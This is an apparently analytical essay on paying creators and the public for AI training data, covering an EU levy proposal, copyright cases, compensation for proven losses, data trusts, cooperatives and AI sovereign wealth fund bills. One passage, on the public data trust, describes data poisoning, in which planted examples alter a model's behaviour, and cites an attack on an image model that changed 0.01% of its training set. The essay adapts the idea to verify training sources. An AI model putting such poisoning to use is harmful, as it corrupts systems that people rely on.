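Its proposed duty applies when a company sells access, within the EU, to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund.

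In return, the proposal would let developers use publicly available works even if the rightsholder has refused. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive currently allows commercial text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving the right. Content behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, so its owners could still license or withhold it. The rules for content that a chatbot looks up while answering a question would not change.

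Authors could not waive their claim, and only collecting societies could exercise it, so a publisher could not require an author to give up the money in a contract. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay.

The larger part of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed part would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. Open Future does not specify the size of these shares, so all the figures in this example are invented.

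| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU revenue from model access | All developers together, per year | €20 billion |
| Payments into the fund | 3% of that revenue | €600 million |
| Libraries, archives and similar bodies | 25% of the fund | €150 million |
| Creators and rightsholders | The remaining 75% | €450 million |
| Authors and performers | Half of the €450 million | €225 million |
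| Authors of text | 40% of the €225 million | €90 million |
| Authors of text, after costs | Collecting societies keep 10% | €81 million |
| One author | Equal shares for 900,000 people | €90 a year |

A levy payment of €90 a year would be too little to live on. At that rate, a traditionally published author would need well over a decade to receive the roughly $1,575 they could expect per book from the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. But the settlement pays once, for a limited list of books, while the levy would continue and grow with the market.

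Doubling the rate would double each payment, but opening the scheme to five million people who have written something online would cut each payment to about €16. The definition of an author could therefore matter more than the rate, and collecting societies whose members are mostly established writers have an interest in a narrow definition.

Some of the income may also be hard to identify. If a company adds AI to its office software and raises the price of the whole package, it is unclear how much of the increase is revenue from model access. Open Future lists the treatment of "deemed model access" among its unsettled questions, presumably meaning cases like this. A levy that missed this income would favour large companies that sell many other products.

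Contributors would also lose control. An illustrator who objects to AI training would have to put her portfolio behind a login, where new clients couldn't find it. Open Future gave this problem more weight in an earlier essay, *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright*, which proposed a levy but also called it essential that individual creators could opt out. Dropping the opt-out makes the scheme simpler and gives developers something worth paying for, but it is a bad trade for anyone who would rather refuse than receive €90.

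The proposal does give publishers less reason to close their sites, because the fund would pay for work that stays open. Publishers have an incentive to close their sites when private licences are the only source of income.

Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* objects to any payment of this kind, calling it a tax on knowledge and impractical because nobody can determine which training works produced a given output. But a levy doesn't require tracing outputs, because collecting societies can divide the money by a simple rule. Under the British levy proposal, developers would disclose only enough about their sources to support fair payment, and attribution would not have to be perfect.

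### Does the money reach creators?

Creators often sign their rights over to a publisher, record label or film studio, so a payment to the rightsholder may not reach the creator. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports on a paper about this problem by Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law in Amsterdam. She accepts that it seems fair for creators to share in the value of AI systems, but she objects to defending payments in the name of creators' human rights when the creators may get little or nothing.

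In its resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament described widespread copyright infringement by AI providers as "a clear violation of creators' fundamental rights". The resolution is a political statement and doesn't oblige any company to pay.

Izyumenko distinguishes copyright, which a company can buy, from an author's right under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Since 1976 the covenant has protected people's "moral and material interests" in works they created. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 2005 that this right belongs to human authors, not companies. A record label that collects an AI fee and keeps it may well be entitled to the money under its contracts, but it can't plausibly claim to have upheld the musicians' human rights.

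Izyumenko examines two remedies, a general AI levy to support culture and a legal right to payment that creators keep even after transferring their copyright. She finds weaknesses in both. Either could plausibly disappoint creators. For example, a levy might fund a theatre festival but give nothing to the novelists whose books trained the model. A retained right would pay those novelists, but publishers might respond by offering smaller advances.

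*Remuneration for AI Training* raises the same concern about newspapers. Media companies with large archives would benefit from training fees, while individual journalists might not get an appropriate share. The chapter's solution is mandatory collective management, so that a collecting society can pay journalists directly. Open Future's guaranteed share has a similar purpose, but how much it helps authors depends on the percentage. In the invented example, text authors would get €135 each if the guaranteed share were three quarters, and €18 each if it were a tenth.

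More of the money could also go to new work than to old. A briefing from the European Parliament (2025) argues that copyright exists to encourage future creation, not to insure income from existing works. It cites evidence that creators produce less after they learn developers have trained AI on their work. This supports the reciprocity argument, and a fund designed around it would pay people who are still working and give the storyteller very little.

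### Proposals from developers, collecting societies and governments

Mistral, a French developer of language models, called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future then developed its own mechanism in consultation with Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. A levy would give Mistral lawful access to all public content at a predictable price. Its larger American rivals, which can more easily afford private deals, would have to pay too. Mistral's support suggests that developers could accept a levy, but it also gives creators a reason to check that the rate isn't too low.

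In 2024, without waiting for a new law, the German music collecting society GEMA published a licence model that asks generative AI providers for 30% of their net revenue. The licence covers only music, and its rate is far higher than a general levy could charge. If the societies for books, pictures and films each charged a general-purpose chatbot the same rate, the four licences would cost 120% of its net revenue. A single fund avoids this by setting one total and then dividing it. Unlike a levy, GEMA's licence is also voluntary, so a provider that believes it doesn't need permission can ignore it until a court rules otherwise.

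India's proposal is closer to Open Future's. In December 2025 a government-led committee recommended a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed but require them to pay statutory royalties. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* explains that the royalties would depend on revenue and that collecting societies would pass them to registered rightsholders. It criticises the plan for ignoring the wider information commons, such as Wikipedia. Registration would also be an obstacle for someone like the storyteller, who may not know that anyone has used her recordings.

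The committee promised a second paper within two months. It had not produced one by 4 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

An Australian parliamentary committee published its final report on AI, with more than 40 recommendations, on 24 November 2026 (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). In Recommendation 31, the committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rightsholders to be paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the committee didn't explain how this would work. Draft legislation is due in early 2027.

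The recommendation refers to companies that train large language models in Australia. Read literally, it would not cover a model that a company trains in Texas and sells in Sydney, whereas Open Future's trigger would. In 2024 an Australian Senate committee had already asked the government, in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report*, to ensure that developers license and pay for copyrighted training works. The committee also wanted urgent talks on a way to pay creators when companies sell AI output based on the creators' work.

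Australian creators have a fairly strong legal position to protect. Mallesons' *Why are there no copyright class actions* reports that the Attorney-General ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the music collecting society APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. A compulsory scheme would take away some of that control. This probably helps explain why rightsholders have opposed levies elsewhere, even though a levy would pay many of them more than they get now.

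On 20 November the Australian firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. Bansal observes that a payment scheme would let developers train on people's data if they paid for it, while plaintiffs in a class action would argue that developers needed consent.

The UK government has moved away from its first plan without choosing another. It originally preferred a broad copyright exception with an opt-out, but its *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* acknowledges that most respondents to its consultation rejected this. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the report also suggested that any future exception should cover only lawfully obtained material and could include statutory remuneration. In October 2026, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to the responsible minister that the government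 had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take, and asked which department was now in charge (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

### Do courts already require payment?

The value of a statutory claim depends on what contributors could get without it. If training needs permission, a levy takes away their power to refuse; otherwise, it gives them money they would never have received. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), written for the organisation Creative Commons, lists recent outcomes, which are mixed.

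| Case | Outcome | Is payment due for training? |
|---|---|---|
| *Kneschke v. LAION*, Germany | Non-profit research bodies may copy works from the web to build training datasets | Not from such bodies |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Germany | ChatGPT infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in the model and reproducing them | In effect yes, for lyrics the model has memorised |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, UK | The image model Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because it stores no copies of works | Undecided |
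| *ANI v. OpenAI*, India | Training appears to be fair dealing, at an early stage of the case | Not for now |

In the British case, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had failed to show that the training took place in the UK, so the main question remains open. The German ruling on lyrics helps songwriters whose words a chatbot can recite, but it does much less for the storyteller, since a speech model can learn from her pronunciation without being able to repeat her stories.

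In India, the Delhi High Court refused on 24 July 2026 to block ChatGPT while the news agency ANI's lawsuit continues. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports the judge's view that developing a language model would be economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. This is a strong argument against separate licences but a weak one against the government committee's plan, which would replace them with a single compulsory licence. ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law recognises fair dealing, not the broader American-style fair use. In September the court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

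*Like Company v. Google* is the important case for the EU as a whole. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, argued that training generally falls within the exception for text and data mining, but that reproducing protected content in answers may infringe copyright. Hetzscholdt (2026) lists ineffective opt-outs among the problems the opinion leaves unsolved (*In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training*). The opinion does not bind the judges. If they followed it, European rightsholders could still refuse or charge for training by reserving their rights, but people who had not done so would have no claim and would benefit most from Open Future's fund.

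### Paying only for proven losses

The economist Joshua Gans would let developers train on everything without permission, and would pay only the creators who lose money as a result. His essay "Permission to Learn" appeared on 28 October 2026, and Brinsa describes its terms. Creators could not stop developers from training on their work. Nor could they claim statutory damages for training copies, the fixed sums per work that gave the *Bartz* plaintiffs so much leverage. Once a company had released a model, a creator whose losses passed a threshold could recover them in full:

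compensation = profit if the AI had never existed − actual profit

Suppose the threshold is €10,000. A novelist who would have earned €30,000 without AI and now earns €18,000 could claim €12,000. A colleague whose income fell from €30,000 to €22,000 would get nothing, because her loss is only €8,000. These figures are invented, and Gans has not specified a threshold.

Gans bases the proposal on a distinction between small and large models. In *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, he thinks ordinary copyright works well when a developer needs a small body of specific content, because the two sides can find each other and negotiate. With a large model, each item adds very little, and nobody can tell in advance whose sales the model will damage. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats negotiation in this case as impossible because of its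 costs. He also uses the lack of harm to explain why nobody charges people for learning from books. One more reader is unlikely to damage an author's sales, so authors still have reason to write.

The proposal would pay the people AI has hurt, whereas a levy pays everyone in the scheme, including authors whose sales have risen. If the proposal worked as intended, creators would have the same incentive to produce new work as they had before AI, and developers would have a reason to stop their models from reproducing their training data.

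Proving a loss is difficult because the formula compares real income with hypothetical income, which no one can observe. A novelist's sales might have fallen because of AI, a weak book or a recession. Several companies sell competing models, so she would also need to show which of them reduced her sales. An illustrator may lose commissions to a model that never trained on her pictures, and it is then doubtful that she would have a copyright claim. Several of Gans's own books were in a pirated dataset used to train language models, and he writes that he can't tell from this whether he lost any sales to a model.

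Brinsa's main objection is about who pays to establish each creator's loss. In the version of Gans's economic model that Brinsa discusses, everyone can see that loss once the AI is on the market, so nobody has to hire an expert or fight for access to records. Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". If an expert charged the novelist €15,000 to establish her €12,000 loss, she would be better off not claiming. The incentives would then fail too, because developers would have little to fear from claims that nobody could afford to bring.

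Legislators could reduce this problem by making developers pay for the experts or by letting writers claim as a group. But a group claim would probably have to rely on average losses, which would make the scheme more like a levy.

Brinsa points out another risk, that creators could lose their claim over training and never receive the compensation meant to replace it. Gans supported OpenAI's fair use defence with a brief in the case brought by The New York Times and others. Courts can accept that defence without Congress, but only Congress can create the compensation he proposes. Gans doesn't want creators to go unpaid, since he supports payment and licensing where bargaining can work. But the risk is a good reason to introduce the permission to train and the compensation together.

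### Whom copyright leaves out

A story told for generations usually has no identifiable author, and copyright expires even where an author once existed. The woman who recorded her stories might have a performer's right in her own telling, but her community would have no claim to the tradition behind it. The university that made the recordings could have rights in them too. If the university were in Europe, Open Future's fund might pay it twice, as a rightsholder and as an archive, and pay the community nothing.

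Some companies also use people's conversations with chatbots to improve their models, and a correction from an experienced nurse may be more useful than another web page. But a short question or correction is rarely original enough for copyright, and the terms of service usually let the company use longer passages. Private conversations would not trigger Open Future's levy because they are not publicly available content. Clicks and votes would not trigger it either, and copyright does not protect them even when they are public.

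Patients have the weakest position under copyright, since a brain scan or blood test is not their creative work. European law gives a separate right to whoever invests substantially in building a database, but that would usually be the hospital or a company. A levy based on this right could help fund the hospital without giving the patient a claim.

A government could put the same charge on AI revenue without relying on copyright, and spend the money on clinics, language teaching or payments to every resident. This spending would reach the storyteller's neighbours and the patients. But the charge would be an ordinary tax, so what they received would depend on each year's budget, whereas an author with a statutory claim could take the fund to court.

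## Could contributors or the public own part of the model?

Under levies and taxes, the developer still owns the model. Ownership would also give contributors or the public a claim on future returns and possibly a vote on how the company behaves. What they would gain depends largely on what exactly they own.

The woman who recorded her stories could own the recordings, and could charge for copies or refuse to allow them. But this helps her only until the company has its copy, because after training it can delete her files and keep selling the product.

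A contributor could instead own part of the model's weights, the parameters that determine its output. Whoever holds the weights file can run, copy or alter the model. But the file only works as a whole, so a co-owner would in practice hold a contract, which might give her part of the model's income or a vote on who may use it. If the contract covered only the first version, it would be worth very little once customers moved to the second.

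Shares in the company would give contributors a stake in every version of the model. Shares usually carry both a right to income, through dividends and the resale price, and a right to vote. A company can separate these rights, which is how Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the vote. Contributors could therefore receive a large share of the profits without any say in decisions, or a board seat without any income.

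### A public trust for the data

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a national public trust for training data, probably in the United States or Britain. Its trustees would have to act in the public's interest, and it would work as follows:

1. The trust copies text and images from the web, documents them and sets aside material that poses safety risks.
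2. It adds data that it can't scrape. Users of a site such as Reddit could opt in, and the government could order companies such as Google to hand over their users' data. Paid annotators could contribute their ratings of models' answers.
3. Commercial developers license the collection and promise to train on nothing else.
4. The trust checks that they have kept the promise.
5. Developers pay a percentage of their revenue into public funds. If an image model trained on artists' work, for example, the money could pay for grants to artists.

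The storyteller would not own anything herself under this plan, but the trust could bargain on her behalf. One speaker who threatens to withhold her recordings has almost no bargaining power, while a trust that controlled everyone's data could withhold all of it. The trust could also set non-financial conditions, such as outside audits.

The most original part of the proposal is how the trust would check whether a model was trained on its data. The trust would hide pairs of odd questions and answers in the data without telling the developer what they were, then test whether the model gave those answers. This borrows from data poisoning, an attack in which someone plants examples that change a model's behaviour. One such attack worked on an image model after altering only 0.01% of its training set.

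The hidden pairs could show that a developer used the trust's data, but not that it used no other data. To let the trust check for other data, the developer would save copies of the model throughout training and record which data it used between one copy and the next. The trust would repeat some of these stretches of training and see whether it got the same result. Repeating all of them would take as much computation as training the model, so the trust would have to choose a sample, and no known way of choosing one is guaranteed to detect cheating. The trust would also need to check that the model on sale is the one it inspected. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and don't know whether any method of hiding the pairs would meet all their requirements.

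It is less clear why a developer would sign up. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping is infeasible, partly because researchers and archives scrape too. They suggest a label like the Fair Trade mark, and point out that the trust could reduce developers' work and legal risk. These benefits might attract a small company, but a large one already has its own crawlers and copies of the web. Getting large developers to join would probably require another of their suggestions, a law that requires the trust's permission to train a commercial model on scraped data.

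With such a law, the trust's finances would resemble the European levy on revenue from model access. The trust would also have the power to refuse, which is valuable only if the trustees use it well. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might buy influence over the board, or that a government might demand data for its intelligence services. They suggest making the trust independent, as central banks are, and funding it from the royalties, but leave the rest of its governance to whoever sets it up.

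Three years ago, they also advised setting up a trust early because they expected it to lose leverage if developers learned to train on text written by models.

### Cooperatives and user-owned models

Contributors could own a model through a cooperative without waiting for a government to act. A cooperative's members own the business, usually with one vote each, and share any surplus. For a speech model, the speakers would license their recordings to the cooperative, which would build the model and sell access to it. The members would decide how to divide the surplus.

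Suppose 2,000 speakers of the storyteller's language did this. If sales came to $200,000 a year and running costs to $120,000, the remaining $80,000 would give each member $40. The members could instead vote to spend that money on a free version for schools. They could also refuse to sell to a company they distrusted.

Cooperatives can pay people who supply creative work. Stocksy, a Canadian picture agency owned by its photographers, has paid them royalties and dividends. But that money came from selling pictures, so the example shows only that the legal form works.

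Vana, a company that helps people pool their personal data, comes closer to a user-owned model. Contributors receive tokens, which are tradable digital units that can give holders votes and a claim on income. In 2025 Vana and the company Flower AI trained a language model called Collective-1 partly on pooled personal data. It had seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and did not compete with the leading commercial models. A token is worth only what someone will pay for it, so handing out tokens is weak evidence that contributors have earned anything.

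Cost is the main obstacle. The $190 million estimated for training Gemini Ultra would come to $4,750 for each of the 40,000 speakers of the storyteller's language, not including the cost of running the model for customers. A cooperative could sell shares to investors, but they would probably want control in return for that much money.

The cheaper route is to adapt a model whose weights are free to download, using the members' recordings. This is realistic because adaptation can take very little data. The cooperative would own the adapted version and the recordings, but would depend on another company for the next base model. It would also be in an awkward moral position, because the base model was trained on data from millions of people who were never paid, and the cooperative would owe them whatever other developers owe.

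Contributors could also own a small part of an ordinary company. Huang and Siddarth suggest offering stakes in return for feedback and specialist data. This would spare contributors the cost of building a model, but they would be minority shareholders, whose votes rarely decide anything.

### Half of each company, paid in stock

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the American public to own half of the largest AI companies. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments, often funded by oil revenue.

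Sanders applies the common inheritance argument to company stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article that previewed the bill, he wrote that AI is built on "our collective intelligence", including books, code, conversations and images spanning generations. He concluded that the wealth it generates must benefit humanity.

The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Each would pay a tax in newly issued stock, enough to give the Treasury 50% of the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

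The Treasury would receive the same proportion of every class of stock, including any with extra votes. Anthropic's founders' share of the vote would fall from 50.1% to about 25%. A fund with exactly half the votes could block a proposal but couldn't pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. In practice some shareholders don't vote, so the fund would usually win.

The U.S. Senate text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also covers any stock a company issues later, although Sanders calls the tax "one-time". Whenever a company issued a share to an employee or investor, it would have to issue another to the fund. If investors paid $20 billion for new stock, half of that value, $10 billion, would belong to the public. This would protect the fund from dilution, but it would be very costly for companies still raising enormous sums to pay for chips, and would give them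 a strong reason to borrow instead.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would choose the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the fund's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those shares allow. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicted with the company's financial interests.

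The bill describes AI as the product of writers, artists and musicians, but it reserves none of the seven seats for contributors. There are places for labour, privacy, national security and experience in managing funds, and a novelist or translator would need to qualify under one of those headings.

The tax also reaches well beyond companies that train models, to data centres, advanced robotics and the chips that AI data centres use. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that half of the covered companies is worth $7 trillion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, so half of it would supply only about 6% of the fund. A chip maker may never have copied anyone's writing. Sanders could answer that its chips sell so well because the models that run on them learned from human writing, but that connection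 is much looser than the one between a developer and its training data.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" two months earlier, in an April policy paper. Gardels quotes the proposal in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The quoted passage doesn't mention votes, and it leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out who would put in the money. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

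Gardels cites an earlier, more specific suggestion from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that companies worth more than a certain amount pay 2.5% of their value in shares each year. This sounds far milder than Sanders's bill, but if companies issued new stock to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 22% of them after ten years and half after about 27.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join. But Anthropic has supported the general idea of national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and its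 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income.

The table assumes that each fund pays out 5% of its value a year, the rate in Sanders's bill. OpenAI hasn't announced a rate. The population figures are roughly 340 million for the United States and 8.2 billion for the world. The middle row is hypothetical and applies Altman's percentage to all the companies in Sanders's bill.

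| What the fund owns | Value | Payout per year | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $43 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 | $4.30 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | $0.26 |

Six dollars a year would give people little share in the AI boom. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). The payment depends as much on the number of companies in the scheme as on the percentage. If all the developers and chip makers were included, the same percentage would pay a family of four about $400.

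#### After the November elections

President Donald Trump is more open to public shareholding than most Republicans. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that his administration has announced deals for stakes in more than two dozen companies. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but an executive order can't create one. A deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress too.

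OpenAI and the administration had not announced an agreement by early December 2026. OpenAI's wider proposal is still a discussion paper. The company received more than 400 responses, stopped taking new ones in June and began choosing researchers to fund.

Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. Roll Call had thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. But after the elections, Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him in January, Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. However, by December he was campaigning to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which may leave less time for the fund. His colleagues also may not follow him. Even before the elections, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as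 split between compromise and sweeping rules. Trump would also have to sign the bill, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

### Can the government own what it regulates?

A government that owns part of a company gains when the company does well, which may make it a worse regulator. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. He thinks it can't do these things neutrally as a shareholder (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly suspects that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

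The timing of OpenAI's talks illustrates this worry. News of them came six days after the company delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI, it would have lost money with every week of delay. A company that needs the government's permission to sell its product may also feel it has to offer the government shares.

Defenders can reply that the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, and it still regulates them. Wilkins and Tucker add that many other countries hold stakes in major companies, such as Volkswagen and Renault. They think the main question is whether the public gets any meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. They criticise Trump's deals for involving almost no public debate, a fault in how he made them rather than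 in public ownership itself.

Sanders's bill includes some safeguards. The commission would be separate from the agencies that regulate AI, the president could remove a commissioner only for misconduct or neglect, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Commissioners could not own stock in the companies, or work for them for five years after leaving the commission. These rules are sensible, but they would work only if the president and Congress respected the commission's independence.

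In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) argues that owning them would give the government a reason to make sure they never fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout but doesn't stop Congress from using other money, and Congress would be under a lot of pressure to do so if voters were getting $1,000 a year from AI stock.

A stake without votes avoids government control but keeps the conflict of interest. Votes at least let the public ask for something other than a higher share price. Sanders, for instance, wants the commission to have the power to block developments that could cause widespread job losses. But if it blocked a profitable product, every American's payment might fall. Voters who relied on the payment might then prefer commissioners who wouldn't block such products.

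### Would the money arrive?

The $7 trillion estimate is based on June's valuations, and AI stocks could easily lose half their value, which would cut payments from about $1,000 to about $500. Sanders's office responds that the companies would bear any losses, not the government. This is only partly right. The government couldn't lose an investment, since it would have paid nothing for its shares, but it would own half of each company and so bear half of any fall in value.

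Alaska's experience suggests that people can tolerate uneven payments. According to figures in the bill, its dividend fell by 60% in a year, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. But a family can't plan its rent around a payment that varies so much. The bill averages the fund's value over the months of a single year, which does little to smooth payments. Averaging over five years would smooth them more.

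A wider range of investments would help too. Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, so it can survive the collapse of an industry. Sanders's fund would consist entirely of AI stock that it isn't allowed to sell. OpenAI's version could sell AI stock and invest across the economy, but it would then give up influence over the AI companies. Sanders is unlikely to accept that, since influence is half the purpose of his bill.

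Finding the cash is a more basic problem. If the fund can't sell stock, the $350 billion has to come from dividends, as Sanders told reporters. Because the fund would own only half of each company and the other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. Chip makers could contribute much more, but Sanders admits that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. Large dividends would also leave companies less to spend on research, which could slow them down, though Sanders might not object to that.

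Even if the dividends came in, nobody would have a personal right to them. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to Americans and on things such as housing and health care. A future Congress could stop the payments and spend all the money on hospitals. The public would own the shares collectively, through the Treasury, but no citizen would own a share they could sell or leave to their children. OpenAI's idea might go further, since Axios reports that it could place shares in individual investment accounts for American households.

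### Would the companies leave?

Several critics told The Center Square that a 50% tax would drive AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage. Under the bill, a company that moved abroad would still be treated as American if its old shareholders held more than half of the new company, or if its managers mostly stayed in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there too.

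These rules would probably apply to a company that changed only its address, but they exempt one that does substantial business in its new home country, so a developer willing to move offices and engineers might escape them. They would be even less effective with companies that don't exist yet, because a founder choosing between San Francisco and London would know that success in San Francisco meant giving up half the company. Companies would have much less reason to leave over OpenAI's 5%, since investors would lose less than they do in an ordinary bad week on the stock market.

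A levy on sales avoids most of this problem, which is a real advantage over taxing stock, though a levy carries no votes.

### Is AI like oil?

Sanders says AI rests on a public resource "far more valuable than oil". DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. A state that sells drilling rights is charging for its own property, but the United States doesn't own the world's novels, forum posts and folk songs. Many belong to individual people, and the rest have no owner.

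Cameron (2026) likewise argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from the industries behind existing funds for the comparison to work. One difference is that Norway saves its oil money so that people can still benefit when the oil is gone, whereas using training data does not deplete it.

Sanders could drop the comparison and call the fund a tax on very large gains. Governments tax many things they never owned, and the bill's legal form is an excise tax. He would then need to explain why AI companies should pay a rate no other business pays. The claim about collective knowledge is meant to explain this, but it applies to many other industries, as does the common inheritance argument in general.

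The bill is also inconsistent about who is owed. It calls AI a "public resource", which suggests that everyone has an equal claim, but then says that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and other people. The natural remedy for stealing a novelist's book is to compensate the novelist, not to pay everyone the same amount. The fund would not pay her anything for the book, though she would still be free to sue.

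### Why should one nation hold the shares?

Sanders's comparison with oil has another problem. Norwegians can keep their oil money because the oil belonged to Norway, but the bill attributes AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and pays only Americans. The storyteller, whose recordings trained a model on another continent, would receive nothing, while an American who had never published anything would get about $1,000.

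If everyone had an equal claim, each person would get $43 a year. That would make little difference to most Americans but could matter a lot to someone living on $3 a day. It is also more than the $12 the storyteller would get if a company shared out 1% of its revenue by the hour of recording.

This is partly for practical reasons, since only the United States can force these companies to issue stock and no world treasury exists to hold it. Those reasons explain who would collect the shares, but not who should benefit from them. Congress could collect the whole $350 billion and send part of it abroad.

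Americans might deserve more than an equal share if they supplied more of the data. If, for illustration, 40% of the useful training data came from the United States, Americans would get $140 billion, or about $410 each, and everyone else would get about $27 each. Even on this generous assumption, more than half the money should leave the country. Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty, since they define the digital commons as the contributions of humanity but would set up their data trust in one nation. They describe their focus as national and suggest that a broader international framework could complement it.

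A national fund is easier to defend on grounds other than data contribution. American workers may lose their jobs to AI, and American voters have to live with the data centres. OpenAI presents its fund as a way to share economic growth, and Anthropic has proposed investment accounts that give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Neither argument depends on where the training data came from, so supporters don't have to explain why foreigners get nothing for theirs. But a translator in Nairobi can lose work to the same model, and she would get no share under these arguments.

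Votes are harder to share than money. A commission could in principle send the storyteller $27 each year, but she would have no say in what the company did with a model of her language. She could get a say only if the fund gave seats to people outside the United States, and a commission that must include a representative of public safety or national security interests seems unlikely to welcome them.

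## What is owed when one region's data improves systems controlled elsewhere?

A national fund would give the storyteller nothing because she lives abroad, even though her recordings were transferred into the country. The World Economic Forum's council wanted originating communities to share in the benefits when their data mainly improves systems controlled elsewhere. To find out whether this has happened, someone has to trace the data to the finished product and see who receives which benefits.

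### From the archive to the product and back

The company that copied the storyteller's recordings trains its speech model where it has chips and engineers, and sells it mainly where customers can pay. The product may eventually reach her district, at a price the company sets and with whatever accuracy the model has in her language.

Price and accuracy both affect what a person gets back from a system trained on her data. A $10 monthly subscription is trivial for a lawyer in London but is about a ninth of the income of someone living on $3 a day. If the product also gets every third word wrong for her, she pays the same as the lawyer for something much worse.

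To show that the data mainly helped others, a developer would have to train the model with and without it, then compare the change in accuracy for her community with the change for everyone else. It would also have to count how much each group uses the product. These figures are invented:

| | Speakers of her language | English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 500 million |
| Words each user dictates per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
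| Errors avoided because of her language's data | 30 per 100 words | 1 per 100,000 words |
| Errors avoided per user | 30,000 | 1 |
| Errors avoided in total | 300 million | 500 million |

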